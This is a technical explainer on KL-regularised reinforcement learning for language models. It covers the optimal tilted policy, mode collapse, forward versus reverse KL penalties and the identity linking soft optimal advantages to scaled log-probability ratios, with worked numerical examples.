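Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy is therefore the reference reweighted by exp(r/β) and normalised, and any other policy's objective value is lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. Dymetman (2026) proves this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for any reward with an upper bound and any reference that gives every response positive probability.

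*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier, setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. This shows that the net score, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)), is the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a lower net score to one with a higher net score would raise the objective.

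The table works through a case with three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.767 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.379 | 0.233 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.343 | 1.233 |

The weights in the fourth column add up to Z = 2.154, so β log Z is 0.767. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives 0.767 in every row. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.064 and a KL divergence of 0.297, so its objective is also 0.767. The objective is 0.5 for the reference and 2 − log 10 = −0.30 for a policy that always gives response C. C has the highest reward, but the optimal policy picks B slightly more often than C because the reference gives B three times the probability of C.

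β log Z is the soft value of the prompt, and subtracting it from the reward gives β times the log-ratio. This is the central result for a single decision, and with several decisions, soft action values replace the reward. Computing Z directly is infeasible for a language model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens. But Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared.

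As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference. As β goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the responses with the highest reward and divides its probability among them in the same proportions as the reference.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer, q/(1 − q), by exp(1/β), where q is the reference's probability of answering correctly. Dymetman calculates the β that makes 90% of answers correct. It is 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, about 0.45 if it is right half the time, and infinite, meaning no training at all, if it is already right 90% of the time. The same β can therefore have very different effects on easy and hard problems, and Dymetman suggests choosing a target accuracy and working out β from it.

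### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, which describes how likely each response is before any information about its quality. The factor exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, Z is the normalising constant, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Training the policy then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from it.

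Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every response. They attribute the collapse to the objective, which doesn't reward keeping a range of outputs. A range is useful because a translation or a story can have many good versions, and a model that spreads its probability over them also gives some indication of its uncertainty.

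Under the Bayesian reading, a developer first chooses the distribution the model should have and then finds a way to sample from it. Reinforcement learning is one way to do the second step. Another, which needs no training, is to draw responses from the original model and discard the unacceptable ones. If the result is poor, the cause may be either the choice of target distribution or the approximation to it.

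Korbak and colleagues question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a KL term makes language models degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as KL-regularised training. They therefore think the divergence explains why these methods work.

However, the designer chooses the likelihood, exp(r/β), rather than deriving it from an observation. Halving β squares this likelihood, which has the same effect as seeing the same evidence twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how much evidence a reward of 1 represents. Fan therefore calls the formula a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as β. Their account also does not yet explain why expected reward in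 RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

### From control theory to language models

Dymetman traces the KL-regularised objective to Kappen's and Todorov's work on control. Korbak and colleagues recount that Natasha Jaques and colleagues used it for sequence models in 2017 under the name "conservative fine-tuning". In 2019 Jaques and colleagues applied it to dialogue and called it KL-control.

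Also in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL penalty with rewards learned from human preferences. They trained a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then fine-tuned a language model using its scores as rewards while penalising divergence from the original model. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to summarisation in 2020, and Long Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022 to train models to follow instructions. Dymetman credits the work of Ouyang and colleagues with popularising the objective.

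Later work kept the penalty when training on rewards that a program can check. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes it. Some developers have since dropped the penalty because they think it restricts long chains of reasoning too much.

### Diversity at the optimum

Juneja and colleagues give the simplest argument that the penalty preserves diversity. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which is always positive. Every response the reference could produce therefore keeps a positive probability, and the policy can't collapse onto a single one.

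This is true, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the optimal probabilities of two responses directly. Z cancels, and

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 9% and 1%. All other answers have a reward of 0. Because the two correct answers have equal rewards, their odds under the optimal policy stay at 9 to 1 for every β. At β = 1, their probabilities are 21% and 2.3%. At β = 0.1, they are 90% and 10%, and the policy almost never gives a wrong answer.

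The second answer nevertheless becomes ten times as likely. The chance of seeing it at least once in ten attempts rises from 10% to 65%. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the exact optimum makes each one more likely by the same factor, so the chance of getting a correct answer in any number of attempts goes up on every question. The optimal policy for these rewards therefore can't account for the studies Dymetman cites, in which accuracy over many attempts fell below that of the original model.

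Unequal rewards can concentrate the optimal policy far more. If two responses have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, then at β = 0.01 the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the first by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference gave them equal probability, a thousand samples from the optimal policy would have about a 4% chance of containing the second. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is around 10⁴³. A difference of 0.1 between two reward-model scores may be noise, yet it almost entirely determines which of the two responses the optimal policy produces.

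The reference policy can outweigh a difference in reward if β is large enough. Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.9 and a reference probability of 0.09, and another has a reward of 1.0 and a reference probability of 0.01. Under the optimal policy, the first answer is 3.3 times as likely as the second at β = 0.1, but the second is more than 2,000 times as likely as the first at β = 0.01. They are equally likely at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated choice among 100 tokens with two high-reward groups, for which it predicted that the more likely group would change at β = 0.132. The trained policy gave more probability to one group at β = 0.15 and to the other at β = 0.10.

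An entropy bonus also turns small differences in reward into exponential differences in probability, but it gives equal probability to responses with equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum when an objective has both a KL penalty with coefficient β and an entropy bonus with coefficient η:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If η equals β, the exponent on the reference is one half, and the odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1. The bonus also halves the effect of the reward, so the policy gives more probability to wrong answers.

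### Experiments and a proposed correction

In their simplest experiment with a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1, and any other output earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

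The formula explains only the lean towards 1. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so it should never drop either number or reverse the preference. Training itself must have added to the collapse. A likely mechanism is that a policy gradient reinforces whichever correct answers happen to appear in each batch. Only the KL penalty pushes the policy back towards the original balance, and it is weak when β is small.

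Their correction, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good responses become equally likely at the optimum. The user sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, the algorithm takes the one with the highest reference probability, z, as the anchor. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

r(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y))

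In the example with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, the correction raises the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.22 at β = 0.1, which is just enough to turn odds of 9 to 1 into even odds. On the random-integer task, many of the runs with this correction produced 1 and 2 about equally often while keeping the right format.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations, using a reward model. The table shows test scores from a different reward model, the average number of functionally distinct answers, and a measure of diversity in meaning. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline.

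| Training | Test reward | Distinct answers | Diversity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The gain in test reward is clearer than the gain in diversity. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, and no trained model's answers were as diverse in meaning as the original model's. In a third experiment, on designing drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the method it modified. Results on broader measures of chemical diversity were mixed.

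The correction is risky where the reward is unreliable. GX-Chen and colleagues note that it amounts to relaxing the KL penalty for high-reward responses. If the reward model wrongly gives a strange response a high score, the KL penalty would normally make that response less likely, but MARA raises its reward because it is strange. The method therefore suits checks of correctness better than learned preferences. It also treats two wordings of the same answer as separate responses, so giving every response equal probability may not do the same for every idea.

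*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the reward falls as the outcome becomes more common. The policy then tends to choose outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse, and β sets the balance between those proportions and the reference policy.

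### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The formula for π* assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real model can represent only some distributions. Dymetman argues that because of this limit, a small β can cause collapse when rewards are right-or-wrong.

If the trained model can represent π*, a small β does little harm to diversity. As β goes to zero, π* approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the original model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. Of all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original. If the trained model can't represent this distribution, training will produce a different one. With a small β, a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs a large difference in KL divergence, and the easiest way for a language model to be almost always correct is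 to memorise one correct response.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which holds for 9 of the 27 sequences. The original model is correct about 35% of the time. In the trained policy, the last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy can't copy the first token directly.

At β = 0.5, the best policy found in training still spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, the best policy gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to one of these, and at β = 0.01 it gave that one more than 99%. The policy's entropy fell from about 3.1 to 0.04 as β decreased, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model.

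Dymetman also looked for the policy in the same restricted class that best covers the filtered model, as measured by forward KL. This policy was much more diverse, but correct only 39% of the time. The restricted class therefore forced a trade-off between diversity and accuracy, and a small β favoured accuracy. A larger class, in which the last token can depend on both earlier ones, removes this trade-off because it can represent the filtered model exactly. But training from the original model still collapsed when β was small, because early gains in accuracy led it towards a single sequence. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate β largely avoided the collapse.

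Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee. Modern language models are much more flexible than the toy policy, though for some simple checks no standard language model can match the filtered distribution exactly. The second result may be more relevant in practice, because it doesn't depend on the model being limited and would also explain why runs on the random-integer task dropped a correct answer.

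### Forward and reverse KL

Reverse KL is often called "mode seeking", so forward KL is an obvious alternative. It can replace reverse KL either in the penalty that compares the policy with the reference or in the measure of how far the policy is from its target.

With the forward penalty β KL(π_ref‖π), GX-Chen and colleagues find a different optimum:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with the same reward have the same denominator, so the odds of 9 to 1 again persist for every β. When rewards differ, the forward penalty's optimum favours the higher reward much less strongly at a given β. For two responses with reference probabilities of one half and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the forward penalty at β = 0.01 gives odds of about 20 to 1, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the reverse penalty.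 However, the same β doesn't mean the same strength in both penalties, and lowering it to about 0.00001 would make the forward penalty's optimum as concentrated as the reverse penalty's is at 0.01.

The forward KL penalty also leaves more wrong answers than the reverse one. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the optimal policy's accuracy under each penalty when answers are scored only as right or wrong. For a reference that is right 10% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is right 91% of the time under the forward penalty and 99.96% under the reverse one.

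The choice of divergence from the target π* can also vary. Maximising the usual objective minimises the reverse KL, KL(π‖π*). Minimising the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), instead means fitting the model to samples from the target by maximum likelihood. Fan shows that this can be done by drawing responses from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). Forward KL can also use the filtered model itself as the target, even though that model gives wrong answers zero probability. Reverse KL can't, because a softmax policy always gives wrong answers some probability, which makes the divergence infinite.

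If the model can represent π*, minimising KL in either direction leads to it. The familiar contrast between the two directions arises when the model is restricted to a family such as Gaussians, so GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse mostly to the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) links the loss of diversity to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL and, according to Dymetman, reports that forward KL and a symmetric alternative improve both single-attempt and multiple-attempt accuracy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also argues that reverse KL reinforces the first successful solution training finds, and proposes an approximation to forward KL. The two positions differ over how closely training approaches the optimum. On the random-integer task it evidently didn't come close, which supports blaming the divergence or the training process, at least when correct answers earn equal rewards.

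Forward KL also preserved an earlier skill better than reverse KL in the paper on plasticity-preserving regularisation, which trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general conversation. The mathematics scores are scaled so that 100 means no loss during the second stage and 0 means as much loss as with no KL penalty. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reverse penalty scored 26 and the forward penalty 73. On the 0.6-billion model, they scored 68 and 71. On the 4-billion model, the forward penalty scored 45, while the reverse penalty did worse than no penalty.

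The paper's own method applies forward KL only to the distribution among correct answers, so the model can become more accurate without increasing the KL penalty. It scored 72, 75 and 46 on the three models, from smallest to largest, close to the scores with the ordinary forward penalty, and it adapted better to conversation. The optimal policy always answers correctly and keeps the reference's proportions among correct answers, so if one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference, it stays nine times as likely.

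## The optimal advantage equals a scaled log-ratio: derivation and worked example

The formula for a single decision scores a whole response but not its individual tokens. To score each token, we have to repeat the calculation at every step, using the value of the best continuation in place of the reward.

### Working backwards from the last step

The derivation assumes a process with a fixed maximum number of steps. Each action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a), and the objective subtracts a penalty of β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) at every step. The soft value V*(s) is the best achievable expected total of rewards minus penalties from s onward. Q*(s,a) is the same total when the first action is a, excluding the penalty for that action. V* is zero after the last step because no rewards or penalties remain.

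At the last step, Q* is just the reward, and the problem is exactly the single decision of the previous section. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and leads to a state whose best value has already been worked out. The policy can set its probabilities separately in each state, so a choice now affects later choices only through the state it leads to. This is another single decision, with Q* in place of the reward. Repeating the argument back to the start gives, for every state,

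Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s′)]
V*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q*(s,a)/β)
π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/β)

This is the soft Bellman recursion with each action weighted by its reference probability. Dividing the third line by π_ref, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the central result:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the three lines for environments with random transitions, writing 1/η for β. The randomness enters only through the expectation in the first line, so the last step of the derivation is unchanged. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses the same backward induction in its appendix and proves that the best policy in each state is unique. *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients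 and soft Q* (2017) had already treated the one-state version, obtaining both the value and its unique maximiser from the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

The right-hand side of the identity can be computed from only two probabilities for one token, so *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to score an agent's steps.

### A response of two tokens

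Suppose a response has two tokens, each either A or B. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability at both steps, and β = 1. The only reward comes at the end: 2 for AA, 0 for AB, and 1 for BA or BB.

If the first token is A, the second token leads to a reward of 2 or 0, so V* = log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁰) = 1.434. If the first token is B, the reward is 1 whatever follows, so V* = 1. These are the action values of the two possible first tokens, so at the start V* = log(0.5e^1.434 + 0.5e¹) = 1.240.

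| State | Token | Q* | V* | A* | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 1.434 | 1.240 | 0.194 | 0.607 |
| Start | B | 1.000 | 1.240 | −0.240 | 0.393 |
| After A | A | 2.000 | 1.434 | 0.566 | 0.881 |
| After A | B | 0.000 | 1.434 | −1.434 | 0.119 |
| After B | A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| After B | B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |

Each optimal probability is 0.5 × exp(A*), so someone with only the two policies could recover the advantages from the last column. For the first token, log(0.607/0.5) = 0.194 and log(0.393/0.5) = −0.240.

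If the reference policy chose the second token, either first token would lead to an average reward of 1. A has the higher soft value because the optimal policy then chooses AA much more often than AB. After a first B, deviating from the reference gains nothing, so the policy stays at 50/50 and both advantages are zero.

### The same policy from whole responses

Applied to whole responses, the single-decision formula gives AA a probability of e²/(e² + 1 + e + e) = 0.534, which matches 0.607 × 0.881. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence to explain why they must agree. The divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions. Any distribution over responses can also be produced one token at a time, so the two optimisation problems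 are the same.

This gives a shortcut when the only reward R comes at the end of the text:

V*(s) = β log E[exp(R/β)], with the rest of the response drawn from π_ref

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) state this formula for partial responses in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. At the start of the example, the average of exp(R) over the four equally likely responses is 3.456, and its logarithm is 1.240, as before. The shortcut requires deterministic transitions because, in a random environment, reweighting whole trajectories would also change the probabilities of events outside the policy's control.

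In principle, one could estimate V* by sampling continuations from the reference, but rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, correct answers have reward 1 and incorrect answers 0, and β = 0.05. The soft value is 0.65. A hundred samples have about a 10% chance of containing a correct answer, so the estimate would usually be zero.

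### What the advantages average to

At each state, the average of exp(A*/β) under the reference policy is 1, because π_ref(a|s) exp(A*(s,a)/β) is the probability of action a under the optimal policy, and these probabilities add up to 1. For the first token in the example, 0.5 × 1.214 + 0.5 × 0.786 = 1.

This property allows Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, to write the optimal policy as π_ref exp(A*/β) with no normalising constant. Ordinary advantages don't have this property. If two equally likely actions have ordinary advantages of 1 and −1, then at β = 1 the formula would give them "probabilities" of 1.36 and 0.18, which add up to 1.54.

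Soft optimal advantages in a state must therefore either all be zero or include both positive and negative values. Because no probability exceeds 1, A*(s,a) is also at most −β log π_ref(a|s), which is log 2, or 0.693, in the example. If the reference already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the token's advantage is at most about 0.01β, however essential it is to a good response. There is no lower bound, so a disastrous token can have an arbitrarily negative advantage.

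The average of A* under the optimal policy is

Σₐ π*(a|s) A*(s,a) = β KL(π*‖π_ref)

which follows directly from the definition of KL divergence. For the first token it is 0.607 × 0.194 − 0.393 × 0.240 = 0.023. After a first A it is 0.328, and after a first B it is zero. Ordinary advantages average to zero, but these need not, because V* is the average of Q* under the optimal policy minus β KL(π*‖π_ref). In one passage, Oh and colleagues define V* as the average of Q* under the optimal policy, without subtracting the KL term. This would make V* 1.263 at the start of the example and 1.762 after a first A, instead of 1.240 and 1.434, and the identity would fail.

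The average log-ratio changes sign when it is taken under the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues note that, for any policy π, the average of β log(π/π_ref) under the reference is −β KL(π_ref‖π). For the optimal policy, this is −0.023 at the start and −0.434 after a first A. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for the soft value, V* = E_{π_ref}[Q*] + β KL(π_ref‖π*). V* therefore lies between the average of Q* under the reference and its average under the optimal policy. After a first A, these averages are 1 and 1.762, and V* is 1.434.

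When the log-ratio is used to score text, the average score is positive for tokens sampled from the optimal policy and negative for tokens sampled from the reference policy, unless the two policies are the same.

### Two conventions in print

Some papers write A* = β log π*, with no reference policy. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses this form because it is correct for an entropy bonus, which is the setting of that paper. But the same equation also appears in work on KL-regularised training, where it can seem to contradict the log-ratio form.

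The difference is in what counts as reward. A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus the term β log π_ref(a|s), which doesn't depend on the policy being trained. An author can therefore add that term to the reward and treat the problem as ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Marking the new quantities with a tilde,

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)
Q̃*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s)
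Ṽ*(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q̃*(s,a)/β) = V*(s)
Ã*(s,a) = β log π*(a|s)

The state's value and the optimal policy are the same in both conventions, but the action value and the advantage differ by β log π_ref(a|s). In the example, the first token's action values become 0.741 for A and 0.307 for B, and the advantages become −0.500 and −0.933, which are the logarithms of 0.607 and 0.393. When actions are discrete, this advantage is never positive, because no probability is greater than 1.

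Rafailov et al. use both forms. Their recursion for Q* includes β log π_ref in the action value, but they also derive the log-ratio and call it the optimal advantage. Oh et al. also begin with the first form and end with the second.

With a uniform reference, the two advantages differ by a constant and rank actions identically. With any other reference, the rankings can disagree. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the optimal policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. At β = 1, their log-ratios are −0.118 and 0.693, while their log-probabilities are −0.223 and −1.609. The second token has the higher log-ratio and the higher Q*. The first has the higher log-probability because that score also includes how likely the token was under the reference. The log-ratio is therefore the appropriate score for judging what an action contributes to the task reward.

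### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The identity also works in reverse. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and define the reward as

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

At the last step Q* equals this reward, so V* = β log Σₐ π(a|s) = β log 1 = 0. At the step before, the next state therefore has value zero, and the same calculation applies. Working backwards in this way shows that V* is zero everywhere and that π is the optimal policy. Hejna and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an entropy bonus, and conclude that their method always learns the optimal advantage function for some reward, however little data it has seen. Rafailov and colleagues similarly conclude that a language model's logits are always the optimal soft action values for some reward, though that reward may not be smooth or well-behaved.

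Consider a policy that starts with A 90% of the time and then picks the second token at random. It is optimal if starting with A gives a reward of log 1.8 = 0.588, starting with B gives log 0.2 = −1.609, and the second token gives no reward. Under the example's original rewards, its objective is 0.632, which is worse than the reference policy's 1.000.

Log-ratios therefore can't show whether training succeeded. A badly trained model also has a log-ratio for every token, and these are the exact optimal advantages for some reward other than the intended one. Log-ratios measure progress on the intended task only to the extent that the model is close to the optimum for that task.

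### How far a policy falls short

The objective's shortfall has an exact formula. Let J(π) be the expected total reward minus penalties. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, prove that

J(π*) − J(π) = β E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π*(·|sₜ)) ], with the states sₜ visited by π

By the single-decision result, choosing an action from π instead of π* in one state and acting optimally afterwards leads to a loss of β times the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. If later actions also come from π, there is a further loss equal to the expected shortfall from the next state. Splitting that shortfall in the same way at each later step gives the total loss as the sum of the expected one-step losses.

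The reference policy has an average reward of 1 and incurs no KL penalty, so it falls 0.240 short of the optimal value of 1.240. Its KL divergence from the optimal policy is 0.023 at the start, 0.434 after a first A and zero after a first B. It chooses A first half the time, so its expected total divergence is 0.023 + 0.5 × 0.434 = 0.240, which matches the shortfall.

Small divergences add up over long responses. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a response is a string of H zeros and ones, the reference picks each digit at random, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The optimal policy writes a one with probability 0.731 at every position. They consider a value estimate that is correct but one step late, so it never depends on the digit being chosen. A policy built from this estimate is the same as the reference, and its KL divergence from the optimal policy is 0.120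 at each position. Summing over H positions and multiplying by β gives a shortfall of 0.120 in the KL-regularised objective at every length, out of a best possible 0.620.

For small errors in the action values, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error. Zhou et al. and Zhao et al. both use this to prove that KL-regularised learning can be faster than ordinary reinforcement learning. In Zhao et al.'s analysis, the cumulative shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of training rounds, whereas earlier bounds grew with the square root of that number.

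For the same reason, the log-ratios of a nearly optimal policy can be poor estimates of the advantages. Suppose that after a first A a trained policy chooses B with probability 0.05 instead of 0.119, and is otherwise optimal. Its objective is 1.223, only 1.4% below the best possible, but its log-ratio for B is −2.303, whereas the true advantage is −1.434. B is rare under the trained policy, so a large error in its log-probability lowers the objective only slightly.

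### What the identity requires

Oh and colleagues' proposition assumes a positive β, a reference policy that gives every action positive probability, and an optimal policy. The identity applies to a real model only if the model can also represent the optimal policy and the comparison uses the reference policy and β from training.

**β must be positive.** As β approaches zero, the soft advantages approach those of ordinary reinforcement learning, but they become harder to calculate from probabilities. At β = 0.1, the first-token advantages in the example are 0.069 for A and −0.861 for B, and the optimal policy chooses B about once in 11,000 responses. At β = 0, the optimal policy never chooses B, so B's log-ratio is minus infinity, and its product with β is undefined. A model trained at β = 0 that has not fully converged still has finite log-ratios, but they depend on details such as the learning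 rate and the number of updates.

Some training methods limit each update by clipping probability ratios instead of using an explicit KL penalty. Staying close to the reference in this way is not enough to make the log-ratio proportional to the advantage. Oh and colleagues argue that the identity covers these methods too, because keeping every ratio to the reference between 1 − ε and 1 + ε also keeps the KL divergence small, at roughly ε²/2 or less. But in a single state, the policy that maximises reward under this limit pushes nearly every ratio to one end of the range, so a slightly good action and an excellent one could both end up at 1 + ε. By contrast, the best policy under a binding cap on the total KL divergence is also optimal for a KL penalty with some positive β. The identity holds for that β, though the developer would have to work out its value.

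**Full support of the reference.** The optimal policy never takes an action to which the reference gives zero probability, however high the reward, because the penalty would be infinite. The log-ratio for that action is undefined. Suppose the reference in the example never wrote A after A. The optimal policy could not earn the reward of 2, the soft value after a first A would fall from 1.434 to zero, and the policy would start with A only 27% of the time. Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict the identity to actions that the reference can take. A language model's softmax gives every token a nonzero probability unless its sampling settings remove unlikely tokens.

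The premise that the trained policy is exactly optimal is the least likely to hold in practice. In GX-Chen and colleagues' random-integer runs, for example, the answer that the model stopped producing would have a strongly negative log-ratio, even though both answers had the same true advantage. The premise is especially doubtful for tokens that rarely appear in the training samples, because their probabilities change mainly as a side effect of updates to other tokens.

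**The policy class must contain the optimum.** The derivation set the probabilities in each state separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so changing the probabilities in one state can change them in others. In an extreme case, the policy's second token can't depend on the first. The best such policy in the example chooses A with probability 0.637 at the first step and 0.781 at the second. Its log-ratio for a second A is 0.447 whatever the first token was, but the true advantage is 0.566 after a first A and zero after a first B. So even the best available policy clearly favours A after a first B, where the choice makes no difference. Zhang points out that the training method can also change the result when π* is out of reach, because maximising the objective minimises KL(π‖π*), while fitting the log-ratio by least squares minimises an average squared error.

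**The same reference and β as in training.** Comparing the trained policy with some other model π′ gives

β log(π*(a|s)/π′(a|s)) = A*(s,a) + β log(π_ref(a|s)/π′(a|s))

The last term measures how the two references differ and does not depend on the reward. If π′ were an earlier model that started with A 80% of the time, the example's first-token scores would be −0.276 for A and 0.676 for B, which reverses the correct order. This matters in practice because the right reference can be a base model, a model after supervised fine-tuning or the policy from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. Oh and colleagues could use only publicly available pairs of models because most developers don't release intermediate checkpoints.

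A wrong β does less damage, because it multiplies every advantage by the same factor. The rankings stay the same, but the scores are no longer in units of reward. Updating the reference during training also changes the effective β. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 1, makes the result the new reference and trains to the optimum again on the same rewards, the final policy is the one that β = 0.5 would have produced from the original reference. Log-ratios against the new reference give the advantages for the second round only. These are generally not half the advantages for the two rounds together, because soft values are not proportional to 1/β.

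## Four different quantities called the advantage

Papers on reinforcement learning use "advantage" for at least four quantities. The definitions differ in which policy chooses the later actions and in whether they include KL penalties. Only the soft optimal advantage equals β times the log-ratio of the optimal policy to the reference. In the two-token example, where the rewards are 2 for AA, 0 for AB and 1 for BA or BB, the same first token gets different scores under different definitions.

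### The definitions and their values

The ordinary optimal advantage ignores KL penalties and assumes that every later action is the best one available:

A₀*(s,a) = Q₀*(s,a) − max_b Q₀*(s,b)

The subscript 0 marks values without a penalty. The best response starting with A has a reward of 2 and the best starting with B has a reward of 1, so the advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B. This advantage is never positive, because no action has a higher value than the best one.

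The soft optimal advantage, Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is 0.194 for A and −0.240 for B at β = 1. As β goes to zero, these values approach 0 and −1.

The ordinary advantage of an old policy π_old, usually the one that supplied the training data, assumes that π_old also chooses the later actions:

A^old(s,a) = Q^old(s,a) − V^old(s)

PPO and similar methods estimate this quantity, because the returns in their data come from π_old. If π_old is the reference policy, starting with A leads to rewards of 2 and 0 equally often, and starting with B always leads to a reward of 1. Both first tokens therefore have an action value of 1 and an advantage of 0.

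The soft advantage of the current policy π subtracts penalties, including the one for the action itself:

A_β^π(s,a) = Q_β^π(s,a) − V_β^π(s) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))

Here Q_β^π and V_β^π are expected rewards minus penalties when π chooses the later actions. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy-bonus version, whose last term is β log π, to train policies that build objects such as molecular graphs. This advantage averages to zero under π, because V_β^π already includes the average penalty.

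It is also zero for every action in every state exactly when π is optimal. At the optimum, Q* − V* equals the log-ratio term, so the two cancel. Conversely, if the soft advantage is zero everywhere, then π equals the reference tilted by π's own soft action values, and only the optimal policy has this property. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that replacing any other policy with the reference tilted by that policy's soft action values gives a strictly better policy.

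| Advantage | Who chooses later actions | KL penalties | First token A | First token B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimal | The best unpenalised policy | Ignored | 0 | −1 |
| Soft optimal | The optimal KL-regularised policy | Counted for later actions | 0.194 | −0.240 |
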